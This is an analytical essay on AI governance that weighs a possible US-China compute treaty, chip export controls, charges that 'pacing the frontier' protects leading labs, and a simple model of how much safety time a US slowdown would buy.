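Rivals have occasionally agreed to unequal limits. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, and Japan accepted the smallest share partly because the others promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The treaty stopped a costly battleship race, but the navies began competing in cruisers, which it had not limited in number. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw. An AI treaty could fail in the same two ways. Developers could compete over algorithms once chips were limited, and China could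 leave as soon as it could make enough chips of its own.

America could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for verified restraint, but that would give China only a limited reason to sign. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. America might have to offer something better, and the prospect of such a trade could make its allies less willing to enforce the controls in the meantime.

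Export controls could help a future agreement to limit compute, because both depend on knowing who has the chips. The location checks that CAIS wants could serve either. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises the controls, traces them partly to the idea of governing AI through computing power. But China is unlikely to welcome a tracking system designed to keep chips away from it. It would have more reason to accept one that it helped to design and that also counted American chips.

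### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to set the pace of a race his company is winning. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the proposal a "moat", a barrier that protects a business from competitors. Sacks called the November version "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

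Whether they are right depends on the rule. Compulsory audits that cost $20 million a year would be a negligible expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million. A law can avoid this by applying only to the largest developers. A rule that slows development holds back the leading companies. If the leader has to wait 90 days and a company six months behind is still too weak for the rule to apply, the follower closes half the gap. Leaders would gain most from a rule that froze everyone's position, so a government should be most suspicious of such a rule.

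Companies also shouldn't choose the limits themselves. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. Its members would have no company shares to protect, but it would still depend on governments to enforce its decisions. An ordinary legislature seems more likely to set limits soon, though the companies will lobby it.

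### Would pacing give China the lead?

If only America slows down, the time it gains depends on its lead. Let L be that lead in months, s the speed at which America continues, and c China's speed, with 1 as the usual speed for both. China draws level after L/(c − s) months, provided that it is the faster of the two, and by then America has gained

L(1 − s)/(c − s)

months for safety work. If China continues at full speed (c = 1), this is simply L. With a nine-month lead, America gains nine months whether it slows to half speed or to a quarter, and then it has to speed up again or fall behind.

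Amodei hopes for an extra year or two and believes that America can get it without losing its lead. This is possible if China also slows down, which could happen without an agreement because Chinese developers learn from American models and are short of chips. If America slowed to half speed and this reduced China to three-quarters speed, China would take three years to catch up and America would gain 18 months of extra time. Slowing down would therefore not necessarily give China the lead, but it could.

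Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two would not be enough anyway. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then he would go as slowly as America could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

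Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would wait longer for its benefits. Lifland's plan does risk letting an authoritarian state get there first, but the size of that risk depends on how long America waits for China to respond. A three-month pause would use up at most a third of a nine-month lead. If China opened its data centres to inspectors, America would know that a longer slowdown was possible. If China sped up instead, America could resume development while still ahead.
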